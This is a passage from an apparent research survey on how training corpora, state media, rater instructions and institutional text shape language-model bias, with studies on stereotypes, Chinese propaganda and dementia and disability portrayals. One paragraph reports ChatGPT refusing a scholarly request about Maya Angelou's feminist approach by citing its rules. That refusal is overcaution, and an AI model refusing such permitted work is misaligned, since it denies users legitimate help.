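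Kocur measured spelling, which requires no such judgement. Many Polish words that now end in "-cja" often ended in "-cya" before 1918. Kocur told two modern Polish models that they were continuing a 1905 newspaper in the old spelling, and both still used the modern form more than 96% of the time. Showing them four passages in the old spelling lowered this to 45% for one and 77% for the other.

Commercial models have improved a great deal since the 2025 study. Underwood and colleagues report in *Chronologic* that GPT-6 Astra usually comes within about four years of a requested date, judging by style. On writing tasks it scored 71, compared with 26 for GPT-4o and an average of 90 for authentic answers. The remaining fault is caricature, as characters in the newer models' nineteenth-century dialogue say "thee" and "thou" too often, and the women can be exaggeratedly pious. This caricature is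 also a present-day assumption, since it reflects what later readers find most striking about the past.

Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*, fine-tuned modern models on bestselling novels from 1950 to 2019, making a separate version for each decade. They asked each version to complete sentences such as "The CEO of the company I am interviewing for is". With Llama 3, the 1950s version described a woman in 8% of its answers and the 2010s version in 22%. They also asked who had defaced a monument, and the share of answers that pointed to Muslims rose from 22% to 48%.

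Each percentage is based on 50 answers, so the number of female chief executives rose from four to eleven, which is near the limit of what chance could produce. The "notable uptick" that Madhusudan and colleagues see in the 1990s is a rise from two answers to six. The term "CEO" does not appear in the 1950s novels. The researchers consider it an advantage that their method can still get an answer, but that answer must combine the novels' treatment of men and women with what the model had already learned about chief executives from modern text. They also tuned Gemini and Mixtral, and all three models made the chief executive a man in about half of their answers. The researchers take this as a sign that the novels matter more than the choice of model, but the evidence is weak because developers had probably trained all three on much the same web text.

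### From word counts to stereotype scores

In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested more than 780 checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training) from models trained on modern text. Their two main tests, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, use pairs of sentences such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent". The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, after an adjustment for length. A model with no overall preference should score 50%.

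The smallest Olmo 2 model, with about a billion parameters, scored 46% on CrowS-Pairs before training. It reached 58% within the first 7% of pretraining and 60% by the end. Over the same early steps, it rapidly got better at guessing the last word of a story. Yahia and colleagues suggest that the model learns stereotypes along with everything else about which words go together.

To check this, they used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words appear together with how often they would do so by chance:

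PMI(*u*, *v*) = log₂ [ P(*u*, *v*) / (P(*u*) × P(*v*)) ]

Suppose a corpus contains a million short windows of text. "Nurse" occurs in 1,000 of them, "she" in 20,000, and both together in 100. If the words were unrelated, they would share 1,000 × 20,000 / 1,000,000 = 20 windows. They share five times as many, so the PMI is log₂(5), or about 2.3. "He" occurs in 40,000 windows, so by chance it would share 40 with "nurse". If it shares exactly 40, the PMI is log₂(1) = 0. The difference between the two values, about 2.3, measures how strongly this invented corpus links nursing with women rather than men.

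Yahia and colleagues counted how often words occur within 40 words of each other in samples of two models' pretraining text. For the Italian example, they would take the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of "Italy" and "lazy" and subtract that of "Italy" and "diligent". They then compared these differences with the models' preferences across all the pairs, controlling for sentence length and word frequency. Before training there was no relationship. From the 2,000th training step onward, the models tended to prefer the stereotype more strongly in pairs with a stronger stereotyped link in the corpus, on both tests. In Olmo 2 the relationship lasted through post-training.

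This is still a correlation, because nobody changed the word counts. Like any measure based on word counts, PMI also doesn't reflect how the words are used. A sentence that assumes a nurse is a "she", a complaint that people always make this assumption, and an accurate report that most nurses are women all raise the figure equally.

The researchers scored 25 existing models to see what happens when the text changes. Each model had a billion parameters and the same training settings, but a different combination of corpora and filters. Scores ranged from 52.0% to 59.8% on CrowS-Pairs and from 59.4% to 63.7% on StereoSet. Removing Reddit from one corpus moved the model's CrowS-Pairs score only from 56.2% to 56.3%, though the gender score moved closer to 50%. The largest effect came from a very strict version of FineWeb-Edu's education filter, which kept only the top 3% of another corpus. It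 cut the score from 59.2% to 52.0% on CrowS-Pairs, but only from 61.9% to 60.0% on StereoSet.

Scores also vary when the text stays the same. Yahia and colleagues compared ten smaller models trained on the same corpus with different random seeds. The seed determines a model's starting parameters and the order in which it receives the text. Overall CrowS-Pairs scores differed by at most 3.9 points, but scores for stereotypes about physical appearance ranged from 46% to 65%. That category has only 72 pairs, so the gap represents 14 pairs. The table compares the two kinds of variation by standard deviation, in percentage points.

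| CrowS-Pairs category | Pairs | Same text, ten seeds | 25 different recipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,677 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Race or colour | 508 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Gender | 320 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Nationality | 216 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Religion | 111 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| Physical appearance | 72 | 5.9 | 3.9 |

Scores for race and nationality varied no more across recipes than across seeds. Gender scores varied about twice as much across recipes as across seeds, so the text probably affects them. The comparison is rough because the models in the seed test have fewer than half as many parameters as those in the recipe test, and each recipe was run only once.

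Post-training changed the overall score very little. The small Olmo 2 model scored 59.7% both at the end of pretraining and as a finished assistant. Scores for some categories changed more, with nationality rising from 53% to 58% and race falling from 59% to 56%. In three models, the researchers also added random noise to the internal representation of the group a sentence was about, which weakened the model's preference for the stereotype. They then restored the original signal at one point at a time to see where the preference came back. A signal copied from the model's version before post-training restored the preference about as well as the post-trained model's own signal.

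This result partly supports the claim that post-training can stop a model from endorsing a category while the model still sorts people by it. The support is partial because the tests compare the probabilities of isolated sentences. A finished assistant may refuse to call Italians lazy when a user asks, and still assign "Italians are lazy" a higher probability than its opposite.

### Why era shows and web mixture hardly does

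A model trained on the old Polish press can write a column about a wicked Jewish tavern-keeper, but replacing one web corpus with another usually changes a stereotype score by a point or two. That change seems smaller than we would expect if text from institutions shapes what models produce.

The effect of changing the corpus may be small because the web corpora come from the same institutions. C4, FineWeb-Edu, Falcon and DCLM, which supply many of the 25 recipes, are all selections from Common Crawl, so they draw on many of the same newspapers, reference sites and forums. Ceron and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since the political stances in their four pretraining corpora were almost perfectly correlated. Levine and colleagues raise the same possibility by asking how much of what researchers know about language models is really about the web. If this is right, more drastic selection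 should have a larger effect, as the strictest education filter did on CrowS-Pairs.

Alternatively, the scores may be too coarse to show a real change. They count which sentence in each pair the model rates as more probable, but not by how much. A model scores 100% whether it rates every stereotyped sentence as a hundred times more probable than its counterpart or only 1.1 times. Training on a new corpus could therefore weaken every stereotype considerably without changing the score. Overall scores also hide changes in opposite directions, and later work on the tests' reliability raises further doubts.

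The untrained models' scores are a reason to take the test's coarseness seriously. Before any training, the small Olmo 2 model scored 21% on religion and 57% on gender, a gap it cannot have learned from text. An untrained model gives every token about the same probability, so it prefers whichever sentence has fewer tokens for its length. After pretraining, religion was still far below gender, at 43% against 65%. Yahia and colleagues found that different recipes produce similar profiles across the categories, but some of that similarity probably comes from the test sentences rather than from anything the corpora share.

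Other measures can have the same weakness. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) compared the emotional tone of models' text about men and women with that of Wikipedia. Models trained on a health-care corpus showed no significant shift for either gender, while a GPT-2 model trained on another dataset became slightly more negative about men. Medical text may differ little from Wikipedia in tone, or tone may be too crude a measure to detect how clinicians write about patients.

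Coarse scores better explain the similarity in results for race, nationality and physical appearance, because a new seed changes those results as much as a new recipe does. They cannot explain all of it, since recipes clearly matter more than seeds for gender, and the strict education filter had a far larger effect than the seeds did. Shared sources probably account for some of the remaining similarity.

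The effects of era and mixture are also hard to compare directly, because the evidence on era consists of surprise, spelling, period questions and sample outputs, while the evidence on mixture consists of stereotype scores. Kocur declined to use CrowS-Pairs on the Polish models because its categories and wording are modern. Changing the era also changes the laws, the vocabulary, the print quality, the world the text describes and the institutions that wrote it.

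To settle part of the question, researchers could give Talkie and its twin sentence pairs that a reader in 1930 would have understood, and record both how often and how strongly each model prefers the stereotype. If the two models preferred it about equally often but with sharply different strength, the usual scores, which count only how often, would be too coarse. If how often also differed sharply, the small differences among web recipes would more likely reflect shared sources. Neither result would identify the institution responsible. To identify it, researchers need to change one institution's share of the text and keep the rest fixed, as Liu did with court records and another team did by giving a model extra pretraining on scripted news.

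## A linked case study: state-controlled media and model answers

Researchers usually study a corpus and a model's answers in separate projects, so readers have to guess how the corpus led to the answers. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to connect the two by following one institution's text from source to output. *Nature* published their six studies together in May.

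The institution is China's Publicity Department, the Communist Party body that directs the news media by restricting and promoting stories. Waight and colleagues used two collections of what they call state-coordinated media. One holds about 530,000 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had traced to government scripts. The other holds about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the official doctrine of Xi Jinping Thought.

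### From government scripts to training text

The researchers first looked for this text in CulturaX, an open corpus derived from Common Crawl, which contains 189 million Chinese documents. They broke each document into overlapping five-word sequences and calculated the cosine similarity of each pair of documents, which is 0 when they share no sequences and 1 when they contain the same ones in the same proportions. If two documents each have 100 distinct sequences and share 20, their similarity is 20 / √(100 × 100) = 0.2. The researchers counted a similarity of 0.2 or more as a match. Two research assistants read a sample of pairs just above that threshold. One judged that 86% of them involved copying, either from each other or from a shared source, and the other judged that 95% did.

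About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese text. The share was similar for documents that mention football or the weather, but ranged from 3.3% to 24% for those that mention particular leaders or political institutions. Waight and colleagues note that 1.64% is about 41 times the share of documents from Chinese Wikipedia's own site. But this compares documents identified by copied wording with documents identified by web address. When they searched in the same way for wording copied from Wikipedia, the ratio fell to about 12.

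Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked every official outlet would still take in most of this wording. The ten sites with the most matches include those of a biotechnology company and a machinery manufacturer. Most matches involve only part of a page, so 1.64% is the share of documents that contain state wording, not the share that are propaganda. Like other word counts, the method cannot distinguish endorsing a slogan from criticising it.

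Because the training text of commercial models is secret, Waight and colleagues tested whether five models from OpenAI and Anthropic had memorised the state's phrases. They picked the 1,000 twenty-word sequences most distinctive of the state-coordinated articles and the 1,000 most distinctive of the rest of the Chinese web. They gave each model the first ten words of each sequence and counted how many characters they would have to add, delete or replace to turn its continuation into the real ending. They treated the phrase as memorised if that count was less than 40% of the length of the longer of the two texts.

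The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, at least as high a rate as for the web phrases. One exact completion was the end of a slogan about the "Four Consciousnesses", the "Four Confidences" and the "Two Upholds". Many web phrases were just as formulaic, such as disclaimers on reprinted articles, and the state phrases were on average harder to predict. However, the cut-off for counting a completion as a match is generous. For example, it accepted an ending about countries that want to keep their own culture when the original was about independence.

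This makes it very likely that the companies trained their models on state-coordinated wording. It does not show how much they used, or whether a model learned a slogan from a newspaper or from another site that quoted it. The models could also complete some randomly chosen three-sentence passages from widely reprinted articles, which is harder to explain if they had learned only slogans.

### Changing the training text

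A model can memorise a slogan without taking a different view of the government. To test whether the text changes answers, Waight and colleagues used Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters that had seen very little Chinese. They gave separate copies further pretraining on one of three kinds of Chinese text:

- scripted news articles;
- unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, with similar topics, dates and lengths;
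- general web pages that did not match the state's text.

Every copy then received the same post-training, almost all of it in English. GPT-4o compared each copy's answers to 144 questions about China with the answers from a base model that had received only the post-training.

After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the copy gave the more favourable answer in Chinese almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. The other two kinds of text also raised this percentage, but by less. Like the stereotype scores, these percentages do not measure how much more favourable the answers became, but sample answers from copies trained on 64,000 documents give some idea.

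| Further training text | "Is China an autocracy?" | "Are Chinese local elections fair and just?" |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government | To a certain extent; they follow the law, and someone monitors the results |
| Scripted news | No, it is a democratic country whose system "fully reflects people's democracy" | Yes; the government oversees voters strictly and punishes misconduct |
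| Unscripted state-controlled news | No, it is a socialist state with a hybrid system | Yes, but with problems, such as candidates needing government approval |
| General Chinese web pages | Yes, led by the Communist Party | Yes, under a multi-party system with free voting |

On the first question, the copy trained on scripted news kept the category "democracy" but changed what belongs in it. The second question gave a less clear result. The answer from the copy trained on web pages was more favourable than the answer from the one trained on unscripted news, and was wrong about the multi-party system. Single answers are therefore weak evidence, and the pattern across all 144 questions matters more.

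The unscripted articles covered similar subjects in the same years, so neither the Chinese language nor the choice of subject easily explains the extra effect of the scripts. That effect is good evidence that adding an institution's text changes what a model says. It only partly supports the Foucauldian claim that such text changes categories and authority relations even if the reported facts stay the same, because the researchers scored favourability rather than categories or authority relations, and the two kinds of article may well have reported different facts.

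One of *Nature*'s referees objected that real corpora mix propaganda with neutral and critical text, whereas almost all the Chinese text this model had trained on was propaganda. Waight and colleagues replied that the state's share of the open corpus is large on sensitive subjects. They accept that the experiment shows only a plausible mechanism, partly because text added late in training probably influences a model more. They found the same pattern with the newer Llama 3.1. The effect weakened when they translated the post-training examples into Chinese, so a company's post-training can offset some of what a model learns from the corpus.

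### The same question in two languages

The extra training affected answers in Chinese most, followed by answers in Japanese, whose writing system shares many tokens with Chinese. If commercial models learned from the same kind of text, they should also be more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English.

Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages and translated the answers, so that judges read each pair in one language without knowing which answer came from which prompt. The judges, nine research assistants, chose the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable 75.3% of the time when the question was about China, and 52.8% of the time when it was not. The second figure rules out a general tendency to be more positive in Chinese, but it is an average, and on many of those other questions the judges clearly found one answer more favourable.

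When language models judged the answers to questions about China, the figures were 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for the larger GPT-4o, and 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. In Chinese, several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea.

The pattern held for questions that real people had asked about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, taken from volunteered ChatGPT conversations and two Chinese question-and-answer sites. In a sample of the Chinese political conversations, half the requests were for written text, such as a school essay or a work document, so the slant can reach readers who never use a chatbot.

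These findings do not separate the state's influence from the views of ordinary Chinese writers, who may be more favourable to their government than English-language writers are. Training on general web pages also made Llama 2 more favourable, which suggests that such pages account for part of the gap. But censorship shaped those pages too, so removing the copied wording would still leave state influence in the Chinese corpus. Waight and colleagues list this among their main limitations, along with not knowing how companies train their models.

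For a broader test, the researchers chose 37 other countries that are home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. They compared model answers in that language with answers in English, and ranked the countries by the World Press Freedom Index. Where the press was less free, answers in the national language were more favourable to the country's government and institutions than answers in English. In the freest countries, the answers differed little or were less favourable in the national language. The trend did not appear when the researchers asked about the United States or China in the same languages, so it isn't explained by some languages being more polite about politics.

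This is still a correlation across countries that differ in many ways besides their media. Part of the correlation may come from free presses publishing more criticism, which would make answers in Norwegian harsher without making answers in Turkmen kinder. The trend was weak for questions about individual leaders, especially with the Claude models, which tend to avoid judging politicians.

Waight and colleagues ran most of these tests between 2023 and early 2025. On a companion website, they repeated the memory test, the two-language comparison and the cross-national comparison with models current in 2026. Every newer model was still more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable where the press was less free (a correlation of −0.89). According to the site's *Memorization Evidence*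 page, newer and larger models complete more of the phrases. Larger models generally memorise more, so this need not mean that companies now use more state media.

DeepSeek, by contrast, is a Chinese company under Chinese regulation. Its R1 model gave a more favourable answer than GPT-4o on 99% of the prompts, in English as well as Chinese. Direct control of a developer seems to affect answers in every language, whereas the influence of text in the corpus shows most clearly in the language of that text. An American company could close the gap between languages with more post-training, or by translating questions into English internally. Waight and colleagues point out that this would remove the gap but leave the text that caused it in the corpus.

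The researchers concede that each result has other possible explanations, but argue that state influence best explains all six together. That is reasonable, but they did not trace the effect from training data to answers in any single model. They found the text in CulturaX, the memorised phrases in commercial models and the causal effect in Llama. Training two models on a full multilingual corpus, one with the matching documents and one without, would connect these findings and show how large the effect is in a realistic mix of training data.

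### How much of the web comes from state media

It is hard for a government to dominate Chinese-language text on the web, because so many other people write in Chinese. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched the English and multilingual versions of FineWeb for pages from state media websites and found 118 million articles in 114 languages. Their definition of state media covers public broadcasters such as the BBC, as well as any outlet that a government owns, runs or heavily influences. They used the State Media Monitor database to separate controlled outlets from editorially independent ones. The last column below is the product of two of their figures.

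| Language | Share of pages from all state media | Share from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 10.4% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 4.7% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 6.7% |
| Hausa | 7.0% | 0.2% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 5.8% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 4.4% |

The total was 1.0% for Russian and about 0.2% to 0.6% for English in each crawl. For Chinese it was only 0.2%, far below the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found in CulturaX, because Li and colleagues counted only pages on the outlets' own sites, not copies of their wording elsewhere. The shares for other languages may also underestimate how far state wording has spread. Since 2025 the database has classed the United States' own foreign broadcasters, including Radio Free Asia, as "controlled", so the class covers more than authoritarian governments, and the Uyghur pages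 may not all present China's view.

In the English crawls, controlled outlets' share of state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Much of the later rise happened because independent outlets began to block web crawlers. State media as a whole shrank from 0.36% of English pages to 0.19% over the same period, so controlled outlets rose only from roughly 0.14% of all English pages to 0.18%. The larger change is that independent public broadcasters have largely disappeared from the crawl.

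The dataset also shows how outlets can report the same event with different assumptions. A Russian outlet wrote that "the Crimea peninsula rejoined Russia", and a Ukrainian one that "Russia annexed Ukraine's Crimea peninsula". Both sentences describe Russia taking control, but the first assumes that Crimea rightfully belongs to Russia and the second that it belongs to Ukraine.

Such text can affect an answer even when a model wasn't trained on it, because many systems now look up documents before they reply. Li and colleagues asked four models which country owned each of 251 disputed territories and supplied them with state media articles. When a model received only articles from the country whose language matched the question, its answers varied more between languages. The effect was strongest when those articles were in English and so aimed at foreigners. When a model received articles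 from all the claimants, its answers were more consistent across languages but differed most from Wikipedia's account. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may weigh conflicting sources better.

### Which news owners AI systems cite

*Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher, 2026) examines which outlets AI systems link to in their answers. In a commercial dataset of mostly English questions, five systems showed no preference for state-controlled outlets beyond what their web traffic would predict.

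The language of the prompt changed this result. In a second dataset, Carragher selected users who wrote in their country's language and received links to that country's outlets. The systems cited state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with the same traffic. State-controlled outlets received 16.7% of the links to a country's own outlets when the question was in the national language and 6.0% when it was in English.

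The systems preferred state-controlled outlets only relative to the matched commercial outlets. They cited state-controlled outlets at 1.01 times the rate expected from their traffic, and the commercial outlets at 0.61 times. Paywalls and blocked crawlers could produce that difference without any bias in the model. Russia and China also supplied 58% of the 2,961 citations, and the preference was not statistically significant when each country counted equally. Carragher considers statistical claims from this dataset difficult to defend. The result is consistent with Waight and colleagues on the importance of language, but adds little independent evidence.

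### Institutions without a script

Waight and colleagues expect an institution to influence models most when it produces a great deal of text on a subject, expresses its main ideas in consistent wording, and writes in a language that is scarce in training corpora and mostly confined to one country. They do not list intent as a condition. They tested the idea on childhood vaccination schedules, which health authorities publish in standard wording for practical reasons.

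Researchers asked three models, in the main languages of 59 countries, at what age a child should receive each vaccine dose. The most common answer in any language was the American schedule. In the 487 cases where a country's own recommendation differed from the American one, the models gave the American age 51% to 69% of the time. They were more likely to give the national age when a larger share of the language's speakers lived in that country. For GPT-4o, the estimated chance rose from 8% for a country with 60% of a language's speakers to about 17% for one with 98%. The American schedule probably became the default because so much of the web repeats it, although American health authorities did not set out to advise parents abroad.

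Professions resemble the Chinese case in that they can also standardize wording. Psychiatrists share a diagnostic manual, and hospitals and insurers repeat its terms, although no ministry gives them scripts. If the scripted articles were effective because their wording was consistent, diagnostic criteria should pass into a model quite easily. The Llama experiment cannot show whether consistency was the cause, because the scripted articles may have been both more uniform and more flattering than the unscripted ones.

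Universities fit this pattern less well. Academics attack one another in print, so training a model on more of their work would not push it toward a single position. The model could still pick up the terms that opponents share, but a favourability score would miss this, because a writer can condemn a university in vocabulary learned there. Universities and professions also cannot censor their critics, and journals put much of their text behind paywalls, while governments give their news away.

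A test for professions would therefore need a different measure. Researchers could train one copy of a model on clinicians' accounts of a condition and another on patients' accounts of the same cases, keeping the facts constant. They could then compare how each copy sorts new cases and whose statements it treats as needing evidence.

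## Qualitative studies: rater instructions, close readings and interviews

Researchers read the instructions that companies give to data workers, analyse model outputs line by line, and interview the people those outputs describe. They do this to find out who decided what a label means, and whether a sentence treats a patient as a witness to their own illness or only as a medical case. A score for how favourable an answer is cannot show either.

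### Instructions to data workers

Data workers label the images and text used to train machine-learning systems, and check the systems' outputs. Miceli and Posada (2022), in *The Data-Production Dispositif*, studied this work between 2019 and 2021 on three online platforms in Venezuela and at an outsourcing company in Argentina. They collected 210 instruction documents, interviewed 41 workers, 6 managers and 8 people at companies that commission the work, and did some of the tasks themselves. The title borrows Foucault's idea of a *dispositif*, or apparatus, because they wanted to follow a category from the client's instructions through the worker's task into the data.

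In one task, workers had to assign each photographed face a "race" from a list of White, African American, Latinx or Hispanic, Asian, Indian and Ambiguous. This American list made no sense to many of the Latin American workers. In another task, they marked faces as male or female, using "other" only when the box contained no face. Some categories were missing or hard to match. A worker who went by the name Yolima made the most mistakes on parts of bathrooms, and did not know what the American client would call a *lavadero*, the washboard sink common in Latin American homes.

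Clients also settled ambiguous cases in advance. One search company told workers to "keep in mind only the dominant or common interpretations" of a query, unless they had a compelling reason to consider another. The dominant meaning in the United States may differ from the one in Venezuela. Gonzalo, who labelled social media posts, said a client would not count "kick the latinos out" as hateful and would mark workers wrong if they disagreed.

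Workers who disagreed risked losing their pay. One client warned that "Judges providing low quality responses will be banned and not paid". The platforms judged quality by comparing a worker's answers with stored answers and, according to workers, with the majority's. Some workers wrote guides in Spanish to help colleagues match the majority. Most Venezuelan workers earned between 15 and 60 dollars a week when, by their account, the national minimum wage was about one dollar a month, so they had good reason to comply. An engineer at a German client company defined noise in the data as "what doesn't fit your guidelines". When clients enforce their view this way, high agreement among workers may reflect obedience more than accuracy.

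However, clients need consistent labels. If half the workers label a police car as an ordinary car, a self-driving system will learn a dangerous mistake. The objection to fixed categories is much stronger for race or hatred, where the client's answer is open to dispute, than for vehicles. Practice also varied. The Argentine company drafted some instructions jointly with its largest client, and one platform let workers comment on the results they rated.

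Miceli and Posada found platform workers through online groups and personal contacts, and took documents from workers and the web, so their collection cannot be used to estimate what share of all instructions resemble the ones they gathered. Most of the tasks concerned pictures, search results and content moderation rather than chatbots. The study is good evidence of how a client's category enters training data and why workers rarely challenge it, but it does not show whether a model then reproduces the category. Researchers could test that by training two models on the same items labelled under different instructions.

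### Preference raters and published rules

The people who rank a chatbot's replies have a looser task, and the developer has to tell them what makes one reply better than another. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described how about 40 contractors did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. For the training data, the researchers told the contractors to put helpfulness to the user first, but for the final evaluation they told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The change in instructions alone could therefore change which reply won. The raters agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so the instructions still left room for personal judgement.

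Other workers label text that a model should avoid. *The rise of large language models* (Gillings, Kohn and Mautner, 2024) cites an investigation which found that Kenyan workers had labelled violent and abusive text for OpenAI for very low pay by American standards.

Several developers now publish the rules they want their models to follow. Edgar and Hall (2025), in *Decoding the Black Box*, quote one from OpenAI's Model Spec, "assume an objective point of view". Following this rule means favouring some sources over others, though it names none. A rater who follows it when comparing replies to a question about what dementia is will probably prefer the reply closest to a medical reference work, and treat a patient's account as one person's experience. Haraway's objection to the view from nowhere applies directly to this rule. A defender could answer that a product with hundreds of millions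 of users shouldn't campaign for a cause, and that the reference work is usually right on questions such as drug doses.

Outsiders can dispute a published rule, whereas some of the Venezuelan workers had to sign non-disclosure agreements. But a published rule is only evidence of what a company intends. Edgar and Hall asked ChatGPT to explore Maya Angelou's "intersectional feminist approach". It refused and referred them to the Model Spec, although it had already discussed the intersectional and the feminist elements of her work separately. Few readers of the Model Spec would have predicted this. As developers hand more of the judging to AI systems that apply written rules, there will be fewer workers like Gonzalo to notice when a rule doesn't work as intended.

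### Who acts, who is acted on, and what is presupposed

Critical discourse analysis is a family of methods for studying how the wording of a text supports or challenges relations of power. An analyst asks who acts in a sentence and who is acted on. "Police shot a protester" names both parties, while "a protester died" leaves out the police. The analyst also looks for presuppositions, which are unstated assumptions that a sentence relies on. To test for one, the analyst can negate the sentence and check whether the assumption remains. "The clinic has stopped restraining patients" and "the clinic has not stopped restraining patients" both presuppose that the clinic used to restrain them.

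In *We No Longer Recognized Her as a Human Being*, Putland, Chikodzore-Paterson and Brookes (2025) applied the method to Sudowrite, a writing tool for novelists that runs on language models. In October 2023 they gave it four short prompts, such as "I saw a woman with dementia", and generated 13 texts from each. The sentence in their title comes from one of these texts.

In that sentence the observers act, and the woman is the object of the verb. "No longer" presupposes that they once recognised her as human, and the verb makes her humanity depend on their judgement. If Sudowrite had produced "she no longer recognised us", the woman would have been the one acting, and the sentence would have described a common symptom without putting anyone's humanity in doubt.

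Other outputs give the illness the active role, describing it as a thief that "steals the memory". Analysts disagree about this metaphor because it can relieve people of blame for their condition but can also portray them as passive victims. Grammar shows who holds the active role, but judging whether that is harmful requires knowing the context and how readers respond.

Putland and colleagues also counted how many of the 52 texts contained each pattern.

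| Pattern in the description | Texts (of 52) |
|---|---|
| Old age or frailty | 32 |
| Memory loss | 27 |
| Decay or death | 24 |
| Loss of bodily control | 23 |
| Loss of self | 19 |
| Comparison with a child | 10 |

Some of this is accurate, since memory loss is a central symptom and only about 9% of cases begin before age 65. But the texts overstate women's share of care. Where they give the sex of someone who feeds or washes a relative, that person is always a wife or daughter, whereas about a third of unpaid dementia carers in the United Kingdom are men. This resembles the exaggeration of real shares that a Foucauldian account of norms predicts, though the comparison rests on a handful of passages and on British figures.

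Putland and colleagues suggest that Sudowrite also amplified an older stereotype. Human writers have long compared people with dementia to the living dead, but usually to describe the loss of the mind, whereas Sudowrite's descriptions included rotting flesh and people who smell like corpses. This difference may instead come from the tool's design, because the function the researchers used describes its subject through all five senses and a metaphor, so it generates a smell even when smell is irrelevant to the story. A fair comparison would use descriptions that novelists had written to the same format, or Sudowrite's own descriptions of people with another illness.

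A later chapter, *'No fragrance of life, no essence of humanity'* (Putland, Chikodzore-Paterson and Brookes, 2026), gives the finding some support from a different system. It compares the texts with 171 pictures that the image generator Stable Diffusion made from the single word "dementia". Of the 130 pictures with people in them, 107 showed one person alone, usually against a blank background and looking away. Because the theme of isolation appears in both tools' outputs, it is unlikely to be a quirk of Sudowrite and more plausibly has a common source in English-language portrayals of dementia.

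### Text without an author

The British linguist Norman Fairclough did much to establish critical discourse analysis. He examined the wording of a text, then how people produce and read it, and then the social order around it. In *A Critical Discourse Analysis of ChatGPT's Role in Knowledge and Power Production*, Ahmed and Mahmood (2024) combined his approach with Foucault's. They asked ChatGPT controversial questions and concluded that it favoured capitalism and established knowledge, and suppressed alternative opinions. Their main evidence was that ChatGPT, when defining capitalism and communism, left out the political and ideological side of capitalism.

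Close reading can detect omissions like this one. An answer that treats communism as an ideology and capitalism as just an economic system presents one as a belief and the other as the normal state of affairs. But dictionaries often define capitalism in economic terms too, so comparing ChatGPT's definitions with theirs would show whether the model had added anything to the convention. Ahmed and Mahmood's conclusion that nobody can rely on ChatGPT because it is biased is far too broad for this evidence.

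Gillings and colleagues raise a more basic difficulty, which is that the origins of AI text are so obscure. Critical discourse analysts normally study text that people wrote for their own purposes, and interpret it using what they know about the writer and the setting. For newspaper articles about poverty, an analyst can find out the paper's politics and owner, the type of article, and often the writer's name. Gillings and colleagues compare such a collection to labelled items in a storage cupboard, and a model's output to the product of a food blender. They do not reject the method for AI text, but they want analysts to qualify any claim accordingly. They also suggest treating the prompt, the training data and the fine-tuning as a new kind of context.

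An analyst therefore cannot ask why Sudowrite chose the verb "recognized", as one might ask a novelist, but can ask how often a model produces such constructions, which prompts elicit them, and how readers interpret them. With an open model such as Olmo 3, researchers can recover some of the lost context by searching the training text for the same construction and seeing who used it. If a novelist keeps the sentence and publishes it, the novelist also becomes its author in a sense.

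Edgar and Hall's main study shows how much model outputs depend on the prompt. They gave ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek roughly thirty prompts about Angelou and three of her poems. All three models described her political context, including civil rights and conflicts over race and gender, but they also praised her "universal" themes in terms that, in Edgar and Hall's reading, muted the challenge her poems pose to the reader. When ChatGPT adapted one poem, it replaced "distant destiny" with "future with courage" and described the result as "less specific and more relatable". That explanation presupposes a general reader who would find the original too specific. However, the researchers had asked for versions for other audiences, a request that encourages the language of universality.

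*Feminism is Essential, But…*, a conference paper from April 2026, asked GPT-4 to write about feminism as a feminist, as a sexist and as misogynistic characters from literature. Quoting a line written as one of those characters without mentioning the assigned role would mislead readers about what the model usually writes.

### What disabled users report

The medical view is that disability is a defect in a person that treatment should correct. Disabled activists developed the social view in opposition to it, arguing that much of the disadvantage comes from stairs, forms and other people's attitudes. Someone with a disability can often tell which view a model's answer reflects when an outside analyst would miss it.

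In 2023, Vinitha Gadiraju and colleagues had 56 disabled people question a chatbot in 19 focus groups. Participants rarely found the answers openly offensive, but they did find them subtly offensive and reductive, as *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) summarises the result. Some answers praised disabled people as inspiring for living ordinary lives, and others made a non-disabled helper the hero. *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* (2026) reviews similar findings from other work, in which models tended to portray disabled people as lacking independence, or disability as something to fix. When ChatGPT assessed two otherwise identical CVs, it often overpraised the one that mentioned disability while playing down the candidate's experience.

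In *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (2024), disabled people read models' explanations of why a comment was or was not ableist (prejudiced against disabled people). Many objected to the explanations from Meta's Llama, which often began with phrases such as "this comment may be well-intentioned". One participant said that ableism is ableism whatever the speaker intended. Others thought Claude's explanations covered only one part of the harm. In response to the comment "Are you sure you're not just doing this for ...", Claude wrote about people inventing experiences for "social gain", and participants found this too vague to help.

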